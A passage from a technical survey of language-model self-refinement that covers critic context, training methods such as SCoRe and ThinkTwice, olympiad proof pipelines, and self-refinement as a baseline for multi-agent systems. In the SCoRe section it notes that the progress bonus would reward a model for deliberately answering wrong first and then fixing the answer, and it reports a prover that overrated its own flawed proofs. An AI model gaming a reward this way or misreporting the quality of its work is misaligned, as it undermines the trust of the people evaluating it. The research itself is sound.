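The other remedy is training. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to reuse correct drafts and to start again after wrong ones, using 40,000 of each. On AIME-24, its score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but its score with a correct draft fell from 73.1% to 50.6%. Both new scores are fairly close to the original model's 51.9% with no draft, so the model seems to have learned mainly to ignore drafts. If 51.9% of its first drafts were still correct, one round of revision would bring its score to about 46%, as it would have before training. On the other three maths tests, it gained 2 to 7 points with wrong drafts and lost 24 to 28 with correct ones.

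### Should the critic see the conversation?

A model that reviews its own work in a chat can usually see the whole conversation that produced it, including the request, earlier versions and the reasons for each choice. This history might help the model understand the task, or it might make the model more likely to accept the draft's assumptions.

A model can be less likely to correct an error in its own reply than the same error in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors in one or the other. In one example, the error was giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model stopped there when the error was in its own reply, but objected and answered 2 when it was in the user's message. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's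 own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap.

These results are weaker evidence about self-refinement than they seem. When the error was in the model's own reply, the model was only continuing its text and had not been asked to review it. The critic in Self-Refine already has the more favourable arrangement, because it receives the draft in a new prompt. Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When these errors came from outside the model's own reply, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

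*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the effect of the conversation more directly. Cross-Context Review means starting a new session and giving the model only the finished text to review. Song corrected the paper after its first version appeared in March 2026.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each text, 150 in total. One of these, in a tutorial about login security, was code that signs two kinds of token with the same key. The same model reviewed each text three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

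| Review condition | What the model saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second review, same session | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session with request | Original request and text | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Cross-Context Review | Text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. A program did the matching, and it counted real errors that nobody had planted as false alarms.

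Cross-Context Review clearly beat a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004). Its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26), and its lead over a review in a new session with the request is uncertain (*p* = 0.057). The first version of the paper reported advantages over all three alternatives, but they came from the first of the three runs, when Cross-Context Review scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song also excluded one run of same-session reviews because there was no way to confirm that its records were genuine model output.

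Even the one clear result may not be due to the fresh session. For the second review, the model was instructed to focus on parts it had not mentioned before. If the program scored only the second list, as the lower recall suggests, errors the model had already found could go uncounted. The model also wrote its fresh-session reviews in English and its same-session reviews in Korean, which may have affected the result.

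The experiment also does not test whether a model defends its own bad reasoning. The errors were planted in separate sessions, so the original conversations contained no faulty reasoning that led to them. Such a test would need errors that the model made while writing.

### New prompt, fresh context or different model

A second look at a draft can differ from the first in its instructions, in what else the model can see, and in which model is used. Experiments often change more than one of these at once, and the word "reviewer" can describe a change in any of them.

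| Change | What it means | One model refining its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | The same model gets a new instruction, such as "find the errors" | Yes |
| Fresh context | The same model sees the draft without the conversation that produced it | Yes, if no outside information comes in |
| Different model | Another model, with different training, reads the draft | No |

Self-Refine already makes the first two changes for its critic, which sees only the input and the latest draft. Song describes Self-Refine as staying within a single session. This is true when someone types "now improve it" into a chat, but not for the critic in the original method. The reviser still sees the whole history, so it is at greater risk of contextual drag than the critic, and giving the critic a fresh context does not reduce the reviser's risk.

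The effect of changing the model is hard to isolate. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song had three other models review the same 30 texts. Given only the text, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.1%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%. None of these scores differed significantly from the 28.6% Claude had in a fresh session.

In Claude's best run, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. Mixed pairs also found more on average in the other runs. However, on the 29 texts where both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, those two reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from combining two different models.

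A critique from another model counts as external feedback, since it can contain knowledge the first model lacks. As Song points out, the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) calls correction by another model unsuitable for testing whether a model can improve its own answers.

*CoWriter* (2026) describes a writing system with a separate reviewer agent that reads the document and the writing goal but not the chat history. If the reviewer and the writer run on the same model, the reviewer is just that model with a new prompt and a fresh context, much like the critic in Self-Refine. The reviewer can also look up source material to check a claim, which adds external feedback.

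## Models trained to check and revise their own work

Self-refinement by prompting relies on a model's existing ability to find errors. Training can change how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks correct ones. It can also teach a model to check its work during its first response, as reasoning models do, which leaves less for a second call to do.

### Why imitating corrections is not enough

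The obvious way to teach a model to revise is to train it to imitate examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one. Welleck and colleagues trained a separate corrector this way. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on competition maths with a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that both answered and corrected. They built one training set from the model's own successful corrections and another by pairing its wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes.

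The fix and break rates below are calculated from the paper's figures, which are shares of all problems. The last row shows SCoRe, the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning.

| Training | First answer | After one revision | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections and right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
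| Wrong-to-right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Wrong-to-right pairs and right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

The model trained only on successful corrections, which all change the answer, broke even more correct answers than before. When the pairs also included examples whose first and second answers were both correct, revision no longer fixed or broke anything. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to write a good first answer and then repeat it with few or no changes.

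The other problem is that training changes the mistakes the model makes. As training on the pairs went on, the model got better at correcting the old drafts in a fixed set but worse at correcting its own new ones. One remedy is to keep training the model on its latest drafts. *From Stages to States* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, reusing each model's last two attempts at a training question as drafts to revise. Average accuracy on the paper's test was 1.9 to 4.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, although that gain includes any improvement in the first answers.

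### SCoRe: rewards for progress between two attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The drafts therefore always come from the current model. This alone does not prevent collapse, because a model can get the reward for a correct second answer by getting the first one right and copying it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow.

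SCoRe trains a model in two stages. The first stage rewards correct second answers and penalises the model if its first answers drift from the original model's, so most of the improvement has to come from revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress, which is the second answer's score minus the first's, multiplied by a constant.

If a correct answer scores 1 and the constant is 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3 in total, two right answers score 2, two wrong ones score 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one scores −1. The highest-scoring strategy would therefore be to get the first answer wrong and then fix it. First-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that this happened. The bonus raised accuracy after revision from 62.6% to 64.4%.

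In one corrected example, the model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first calculates the product correctly as 192 but gives the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaces the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and gets a product of 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

Kumar and colleagues report that revision lowered the original model's accuracy on maths by 11.2 points but raised the SCoRe-trained model's by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points come from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The original model's loss also depended on the prompt, which said that its solution might contain an error. With Self-Refine, the same model lost only 1.0 point.

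SCoRe is better compared with a model trained by reinforcement learning to give one good answer. That model scored 61.8% in one call and SCoRe scored 64.4% in two, so learning to revise added 2.6 points but required a second call. Revision helped more on HumanEval, where it raised the score of a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained with SCoRe from 52.4% to 64.6%.

### ThinkTwice: separate practice at solving and refining

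Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkTwice*, found a simpler way to train both skills. Their method alternates between solving problems and refining solutions:

1. The model writes several solutions to each maths problem in a batch, and a program marks the final answers right or wrong.
2. An update makes the correct solutions more likely.
3. For each problem, the program picks one of those solutions at random and puts it in a new prompt with a general instruction to review and improve it. The prompt contains no hint about whether the solution is correct.
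4. The updated model writes several revisions, the program marks them in the same way, and a second update makes the correct revisions more likely.

The draft is already written when the refining phase begins, so the model can earn the reward in that phase only through its revision. This may explain why ThinkTwice works without a bonus for progress.

The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks. GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning method that ThinkTwice builds on, trains the model only to solve problems. Self-Refine starts from the untrained model's answers.

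| Method | Qwen3-4B, first answers | Qwen3-4B, refined | OLMo3-7B, first answers | OLMo3-7B, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.0 | 64.1 | 58.7 | 63.4 |
| Self-Refine prompts | 56.0 | 66.8 | 58.7 | 67.0 |
| GRPO | 62.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 66.1 |
| ThinkTwice | 65.6 | 71.9 | 64.2 | 69.4 |

These scores estimate the chance that at least one of four sampled solutions is correct, rather than ordinary accuracy, so revision can break many correct solutions without lowering them. If three of four drafts are right and revision breaks two of them, the score stays the same. Refinement also doubles the number of responses from four to eight, and four more independent attempts would have raised the score too.

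The comparison between training methods is fairer because each refined score uses the same number of samples. On Qwen3-4B, ThinkTwice leads GRPO by 3.4 points before refinement and 4.5 points after, so most of its advantage is in the first answers. The untrained model gained more from Self-Refine (10.8 points) than the ThinkTwice model did from refining its own work (6.3 points), although the untrained model started much lower.

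Two results are more direct evidence that the model learned to refine. When Jiao and colleagues gave several models the same drafts, the ThinkTwice model produced the best revisions, whichever model had written the drafts. On the training problems, its break rate fell almost to zero in the second half of training, while the GRPO model's rate stayed more than five times that of ThinkTwice's best checkpoint. But some revisions only finished a promising solution that the first attempt had left incomplete, so part of the benefit comes from having more room to write.

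The extra training was cheap. After 300 steps, ThinkTwice had taken 9.42 hours on two graphics processors and GRPO had taken 9.15.

### Training against the model's own objections

A model that revises well on its own may still give up a correct answer when someone argues against it. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to handle this situation. The model answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate context, even if the answer looks right. It then judges whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. The training rewards correct first answers, judgments and final answers, and penalises the model for abandoning a correct answer or refusing a valid correction.

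Each model answered 327 questions and then faced challenges from 17 models, ranging from small open models to frontier systems. Training raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B kept a correct answer against a wrong challenge from 53.3% to 88.9%. When its answer was wrong and the challenge was right, the rate at which it ended on the correct answer fell from 84.1% to 53.3%. The model became less likely to change its answer in general, but its accuracy after a challenge rose by 12.3 points.

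SCoRe did not teach this skill. In a related test, Qwen3-8B gave up a correct answer on 10.3% of all items without extra training, on 12.2% after training with SCoRe, and on 1.0% after training against its own objections.

Abbasloo and Cheng also tried a larger model, Qwen3-14B, as the opponent during training. Average accuracy after a challenge rose by 5.1 points across nine benchmarks, compared with 5.9 when the model argued against itself. The stronger model was therefore no better as a training partner than the model itself. This result is relevant to debate, but it doesn't show whether a second model would help when answering real questions.

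### Rejecting a bad step before building on it

Refinement normally starts from a complete draft, which can cause contextual drag if the draft is wrong. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Step Rejection, a method that removes errors earlier. The model writes one short reasoning step at a time. The same model, with a small trained add-on switched on, then scores the step. If the score is high enough, the step stays. Otherwise the program deletes it and the model tries again from the same point, so the rejected step never influences what follows.

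To train the add-on, the researchers had the model finish each partial solution many times and counted how often it reached the right answer. They labelled a step as bad when this success rate was clearly too far below its starting level. In one solution, the rate fell from 89% to 19%, but no single step caused a drop large enough to distinguish from chance. Some failures may therefore have no obvious "first wrong step" like those people marked for Tyen and colleagues.

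The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition maths problems. The figures in brackets are the number of generated tokens relative to a single answer. They leave out the text the model reads when it scores a step.

| Model | Single answer | Self-Step Rejection | Random rejection | Vote over eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 64.6% (1.21×) | 54.5% (1.14×) | 62.4% (8.11×) |
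| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 30.5% (1.40×) | 20.9% (1.26×) | 30.2% (8.06×) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 66.8% (1.28×) | 60.3% (1.14×) | 70.6% (7.34×) |

Rejecting steps at random did not help the first two models, so their gains come from choosing the right steps to reject. For gpt-oss-20b, random rejection produced about a third of the gain.

### Reflection within a single response

A reasoning model's chain of thought often continues after it reaches an answer, with a phrase such as "wait, let me check". Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of maths problems. Another language model marked every place where a response arrived at a possible answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks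 correct. The researchers treated the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where it might have been more useful.

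The method counts only what happens after the model has reached an answer, so it misses cases where a model notices a mistake halfway through and changes course. The 2% is also a share of all reflections, many of which follow a correct answer, so it isn't the share of wrong answers that reflection corrects. For both reasons, the result doesn't show that checking is nearly worthless. Kang and colleagues also found that stopping early could save 24.5% of the tokens, but accuracy fell by up to 2.9 points, about as much as the whole gain from reflection.

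Training on reflections also mainly improved the first answer. The researchers fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth possible answer, with the same total number of tokens. Training on the longer solutions made accuracy 4.05 points higher. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better corrections for 0.3.

In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with up to 14 billion parameters on maths and science problems. They stopped each response just before the model wrote a word that signals reflection, such as "wait" or "hmm", and compared continuations that began with that word against continuations in which all such words were banned. Small models used these words often but gained less from them than larger ones did.

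Reflection helped mainly when the model could already reach the right answer at least sometimes from the point where it reflected. When none of eight continuations succeeded, adding "Wait, is that correct?" helped only a little, while a relevant hint from a much stronger model helped far more. Hints meant for other problems did little, so the benefit came from the information in the relevant hints.

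Lee, Kang and colleagues conclude that refinement makes a model more likely to settle on solutions it can already produce, while new solutions often need outside knowledge. The two kinds are hard to tell apart, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time. Some of the answers that seemed unreachable were therefore only unlikely.

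### What a prompted loop adds to a reasoning model

Asking a model to check its answer again may add very little if it has already done so several times. On RefineBench, reasoning models revising alone changed their scores by only a few points. Wan and colleagues found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on average after a round of Self-Refine, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Most of DeepSeek-R1's loss came from the Game of 24, where it changed 45% of its correct answers to wrong ones and its score fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. On the other four tasks, it lost 1.7 points on average. It improved on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where it corrected six wrong answers and spoiled four correct ones.

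A second call can still help when the first reaches the model's limit on how much it can write in one response, as can happen with a hard proof. The new call gives the model the full length again, so it can continue from its best work so far. This is one reason the most successful refinement loops for reasoning models are in olympiad mathematics.

### Refinement pipelines for olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants have to prove their answers. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used prompts to solve these problems without extra training. The model writes a solution and then improves it. In a separate call, it checks the proof line by line and lists critical errors and gaps. An optional call removes mistaken complaints from this list,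 and the model then revises the proof. This cycle repeats until the proof passes five checks or the program stops because serious problems remain. An accepted proof therefore takes at least seven calls, two to write and improve it and five to check it.

The pipeline solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. As a baseline, Huang and Yang cite an evaluation by MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, in which each model wrote 32 solutions and picked its best one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 scored 21.4% and GPT-5 scored 38.1%.

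This comparison doesn't isolate the value of criticism. Huang and Yang ran the whole pipeline several times per problem, in parallel or one after another, and do not state how many runs they needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft, so the later calls let it think for longer as well as check its work. MathArena provided better evidence that the pipeline works by running the published code itself on a university competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it.

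In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a model specifically to check and revise its own proofs. They had noticed that their proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They first trained a checker to give proofs the same scores as human experts. A checker can give the right score while reporting errors that don't exist, so they trained another model to judge whether the reported errors were real. Finally, they trained the proof writer to produce a proof and an assessment of it. Proof quality made up 76% of the reward, and an accurate, honest assessment made up the other 24%.

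In the simpler of two tests, the model wrote a proof, assessed it and revised it, for up to eight attempts. Average proof quality, as scored by the trained checker, rose substantially with more attempts. The procedure is close to ordinary self-refinement, though the researchers ran 32 such loops per problem.

A much larger search, used for the hardest problems, starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In every round, the program takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its critiques, and has the model write a revision for each pair, which makes 512 new proofs. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If every new proof also gets 64 checks, one round takes about 33,000 calls. The model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was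 90.

Much smaller models reached similar results in 2026. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that solved the first five IMO 2025 problems by generating, checking and refining its own proofs. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained another 30-billion-parameter model to write, check and repair proofs, then ran it in a loop like Huang and Yang's. On a benchmark of olympiad proofs, it scored 57.6% with a single response and 70.2% with the loop. The loop also raised its score from bronze level to 35 of 42 points on both IMO 2025 and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

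NVIDIA entered a system in the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 points, one more than the gold-medal threshold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a search by three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra: the public release and two with further training. The full run generated about 2.3 billion tokens.

| System | Models | First drafts per problem | Rounds of revision | Checks a proof must pass |
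|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | One | One per run, number of runs not stated | No fixed number | 5 |
| Shao and colleagues, large search | One | 64 | Up to 16 | 64 |
| Moshkov and colleagues | Three versions of one model | 384 | Up to 7 | 16 |

A single run of Huang and Yang's pipeline is still self-refinement, but with a stricter test for when to stop. DeepSeek's large search also uses one model throughout, but it combines refinement with repeated sampling and selection on a very large scale, so its score does not separately measure how much the revisions contributed. NVIDIA's system is closer to a team, because all three of its model versions write and revise proofs, two of them check proofs during the search, and one version often revises a proof that another wrote.

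Mixing versions seems to have helped. In development tests, Moshkov and colleagues found that adding a second version solved problems the first could not, whereas doubling the first version's attempts added little. But the versions shared a weakness as checkers. They gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which each earned one point from the official graders, so their estimate of the system's score at the end of the contest, about 32 points, was too high. A separate panel of models also gave these proofs too much credit.

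## What a comparison with self-refinement isolates

A team of agents that all run on one model differs from a single call to that model in several ways, and any of them could explain a higher score. Researchers compare the team with self-refinement to rule out some of these explanations.

### The argument and its premises

The reasoning behind the baseline has three steps:

1. Compared with a single call, a homogeneous team uses more tokens, can revise its first answers, passes messages between its members and may give them different roles.
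2. Self-refinement also uses more tokens and revises its answer, but it has no messages from other agents and no division into roles.
3. So if the team beats self-refinement, the messages or the roles must be responsible.

Premise 1 leaves out the team's extra drafts. Three debaters begin with three independent answers and usually end with a vote, while self-refinement starts from a single answer. Suppose the debaters' first answers to the treasure chest question are 595, 225 and 595. A vote would return the correct total, 595, before the debaters exchanged any messages. If self-refinement starts from 225, it has to find and fix the mistake. Debaters can therefore beat self-refinement through repeated sampling alone.

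Premise 2 depends on what counts as a role. Self-Refine already has separate prompts for drafting, criticising and revising, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) classes a similar workflow, with a reasoner and a reviser, as a multi-agent system. The label can affect the conclusion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed results from Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) and classed the method in 48 of the comparisons as iterative refinement in a single context. The teams trailed the single agent by 0.7 points on average when those comparisons were included, but led by 0.2 points when they were left out.

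The amount of computation may also differ. If the first critique lists no problems, the loop stops early, and the baseline then uses only slightly more computation than a single answer.

The argument does not cover teams that mix models. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate with Google's Bard on 20 GSM8K problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and together they solved 17. Comparing the pair with ChatGPT refining its own answers would not show how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from having Bard's answers. A vote over independent answers from the same mix of models would be a better control.

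Tools cause the same problem. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that writes formal models of how an environment behaves. Averaged over four quality measures, self-consistency scored 45.8, a single agent with tools for running code, validating models and searching the web scored 69.6, and the multi-agent version scored 75.4. The single agent's gain over self-consistency was about 80% of the multi-agent version's gain.

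Step 3 also assumes that refinement does no harm. If a round breaks more answers than it fixes, the baseline scores lower than a single call, and that drop inflates the team's measured advantage.

Even when a team scores higher because its agents exchange messages, the content of those messages may not be the reason, since reading and answering them also gives each agent another attempt. If every agent receives the same question and evidence, the messages cannot add information about the answer and can only help the model make better use of what it already has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether content matters with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The debate scored 56.7% with real messages and 55.0% when each message was replaced with one of the same length about a different question. A vote over 16 independent samples scored 58.1% and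 used fewer tokens than either version of the debate.

### The baselines in order

Each baseline below rules out different explanations for a homogeneous team's lead, assuming that both sides use the same number of tokens.

| Baseline | What it has in common with the team | What could still explain the team's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Model and first prompt | Extra tokens, several drafts, revision, messages, roles |
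| Self-consistency | Extra tokens, several drafts and a vote | Revision, messages, roles |
| Self-refinement | Extra tokens and revision | Several drafts, messages, roles |
| Several drafts refined separately, then a vote | Extra tokens, several drafts, revision and a vote | Messages, roles |
| One model playing every role in turn | Roles and order of work | Separate contexts |

Self-refinement comes after self-consistency in this order but does not include it, so a study needs both baselines. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) recommends running self-consistency with different numbers of samples and plotting accuracy against compute. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it is more accurate than self-consistency with the same compute.

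The closest control for a debate is to refine several drafts separately and then take a vote. Debaters also draft and revise their answers, so the main difference is that they read one another's. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses isolated self-correction as a control for debate.

A debate between two agents comes especially close to self-refinement. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, treat the context window as a fixed budget of *W* tokens for both reading and reasoning. If the question takes *q* tokens, each message *m* and fixed instructions *c*, the space left for reasoning is

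debate with *n* agents: *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

self-refinement: *W* − *q* − *m* − *c*

A debater and a self-refiner have equal space to reason when *n* is 2, because the debater reads the other agent's answer and the self-refiner reads its own draft. The debate still has two answers to combine at the end. With five agents, each debater reads four messages and has less space left to reason. These formulas assume that the prompt contains only the latest answers, so Self-Refine, which keeps its whole history, has less space than the second line gives. In their experiments, self-refinement lost accuracy faster than debate as the rounds went on, which they attribute to rereading without a vote.

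Self-refinement comes closest to a homogeneous role pipeline when one model plays every role. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) points out that the two are the same computation if each call receives exactly the text it would receive in the pipeline.

### Single-agent reflection in the first debate study

Du and colleagues included a version of this baseline in 2023, two months after Self-Refine appeared, and called it single-agent reflection. Every method used the same version of GPT-3.5 and the same starting prompt. The debates had three agents and two rounds.

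| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.0% | 77.0% | 66.0% | 63.9% |
| Single agent with reflection | 72.1% | 75.0% | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% | – | – |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 73.8% | 71.1% |

On GSM8K, debate beat reflection by 10 points, but a vote with no communication also beat reflection by 6. On MMLU, debate beat reflection by 13.4 points, but reflection scored 6.2 points below a single answer. Comparing debate only with reflection would therefore overstate the value of communication on both benchmarks.

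Du and colleagues describe debate as a combination of reflection and generation by several agents. Their scores allow a rough check on whether debate improves accuracy by more than the separate effects of reflection and voting added together. On GSM8K, reflection lowered accuracy by 2 points and voting raised it by 4, so together they might add 2. Debate added 8, which leaves 6 points unexplained. The same calculation for arithmetic leaves 7.7 points. But with only 100 questions per task, both remainders are smaller than their standard errors, which are about 8 points if we treat the four results as independent.

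The study did not give the methods equal compute, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that debate uses more. When Huang and colleagues later gave the vote as many responses as the debate, debate no longer outperformed it on GSM8K.

### Self-Refine in ADAS and AFlow

In 2024, Self-Refine became a standard baseline for systems that design agents automatically. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a "meta agent" write the code for new agents, test them and use the results to write better ones. They used Self-Refine both as a baseline and as one of the search's starting designs.

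Their version of Self-Refine ran for up to five rounds, or 11 calls, and stopped early if the critic was sure the answer was correct. The revising prompt included all earlier attempts and critiques. Every agent in the table below used GPT-3.5. The reading column shows F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers, and the other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Reading | Multilingual maths | MMLU | Science |
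|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 64.2 | 28.0 | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 64.4 | 28.2 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Self-Refine, up to five rounds | 59.2 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 31.6 |
| Debate, two rounds | 60.6 | 39.0 | 65.6 | 31.4 |
| Agent found by the search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |

Self-Refine scored below a single chain of thought on three of the four tests, although only the drop on the reading test was clearly larger than chance would explain. The searched agents beat every baseline, but Hu and colleagues did not match the methods' costs or report them separately. They put the cost of a full search and evaluation at about $300 for each of these benchmarks.

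The baselines were also surprisingly weak. Hu and colleagues searched for agents using multilingual maths problems, then tested them on GSM8K. The best agent scored 69.5%, compared with 38.9% for Self-Refine and 34.9% for a single chain of thought. Du and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, measured 76% to 77% on GSM8K for a single answer from other versions of GPT-3.5. Something in Hu and colleagues' set-up probably held the model back, perhaps the requirement to answer in JSON. If so, the searched agents may have led partly because they overcame that handicap.

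Self-Refine was a more useful baseline on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. Hu and colleagues took three agents that had done well with GPT-3.5 and ran them on Claude Sonnet. The agents scored 38.7%, 39.7% and 48.3%, compared with 25.3% for a single chain-of-thought call, 26.3% for self-consistency and 39.3% for Self-Refine. All three agents beat the single call by at least 13 points, but only the best one was clearly ahead of Self-Refine, by 9 points. The agent that scored 38.7% makes up to 41 calls per puzzle and runs its programs on the example grids.

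*AFlow* also searches for good designs, but it builds them from ready-made parts such as reviewing, voting and running tests. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, limited Self-Refine to three rounds. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini, averaged over three runs:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | HotPotQA | DROP (reading) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 92.7 | 48.6 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 68.1 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
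| Self-consistency, five samples | 92.7 | 50.4 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 76.0 |
| Self-Refine, up to three rounds | 89.6 | 46.1 | 87.8 | 69.8 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| MultiPersona debate | 92.8 | 50.8 | 89.3 | 73.6 | 69.2 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| AFlow | 93.5 | 56.2 | 94.7 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 80.6 | 80.3 |

AFlow's average lead is 9.6 points over Self-Refine, 7.5 over a single call and 4.3 over self-consistency. Even the smallest of these leads may overstate AFlow's advantage. The paper gives a temperature of zero for GPT-4o-mini, and if that setting applied to self-consistency too, its five samples would have been nearly identical.

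AFlow's largest leads over the best hand-designed method in the table are on MBPP (9.8 points) and MATH (5.4 points). On both, its workflow could run code. For MBPP, the workflow wrote three programs, chose one, ran it against a test and repaired the program if it failed. MBPP has no public tests, so Zhang and colleagues supplied the first test case of each problem. For MATH, the workflow wrote and ran a Python program before choosing among several solutions. Self-Refine had only the model's own critique, so the comparison cannot separate the value of the workflow from that of running code.

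Zhang and colleagues list costs for HumanEval, though they did not match them across methods. With GPT-4o-mini, running the whole test set cost $0.02 with a single call, $0.12 with Self-Refine, $0.23 with debate and $0.05 with AFlow. These figures exclude the cost of AFlow's search, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed designs over as many as 20 iterations. The figures may also be partly estimated, because Self-Refine costs about 4.45 times as much as a chain of thought, and debate about 8.23 times as much, for all four models listed. Self-Refine can stop early, so separate measurements would be unlikely to give the same ratio for every model.

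### Use of the baseline in 2026

Papers on agent design in 2026 use self-refinement less consistently. Prajapati and Mohite make it their main comparison for a five-role pipeline. *FlowBank* (2026), which chooses a workflow for each question from a prepared collection, lists iterative refinement among the standard hand-designed methods. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* follows much of AFlow's set-up but omits Self-Refine from its hand-designed baselines, which are one call, chain of thought, self-consistency and MultiPersona.

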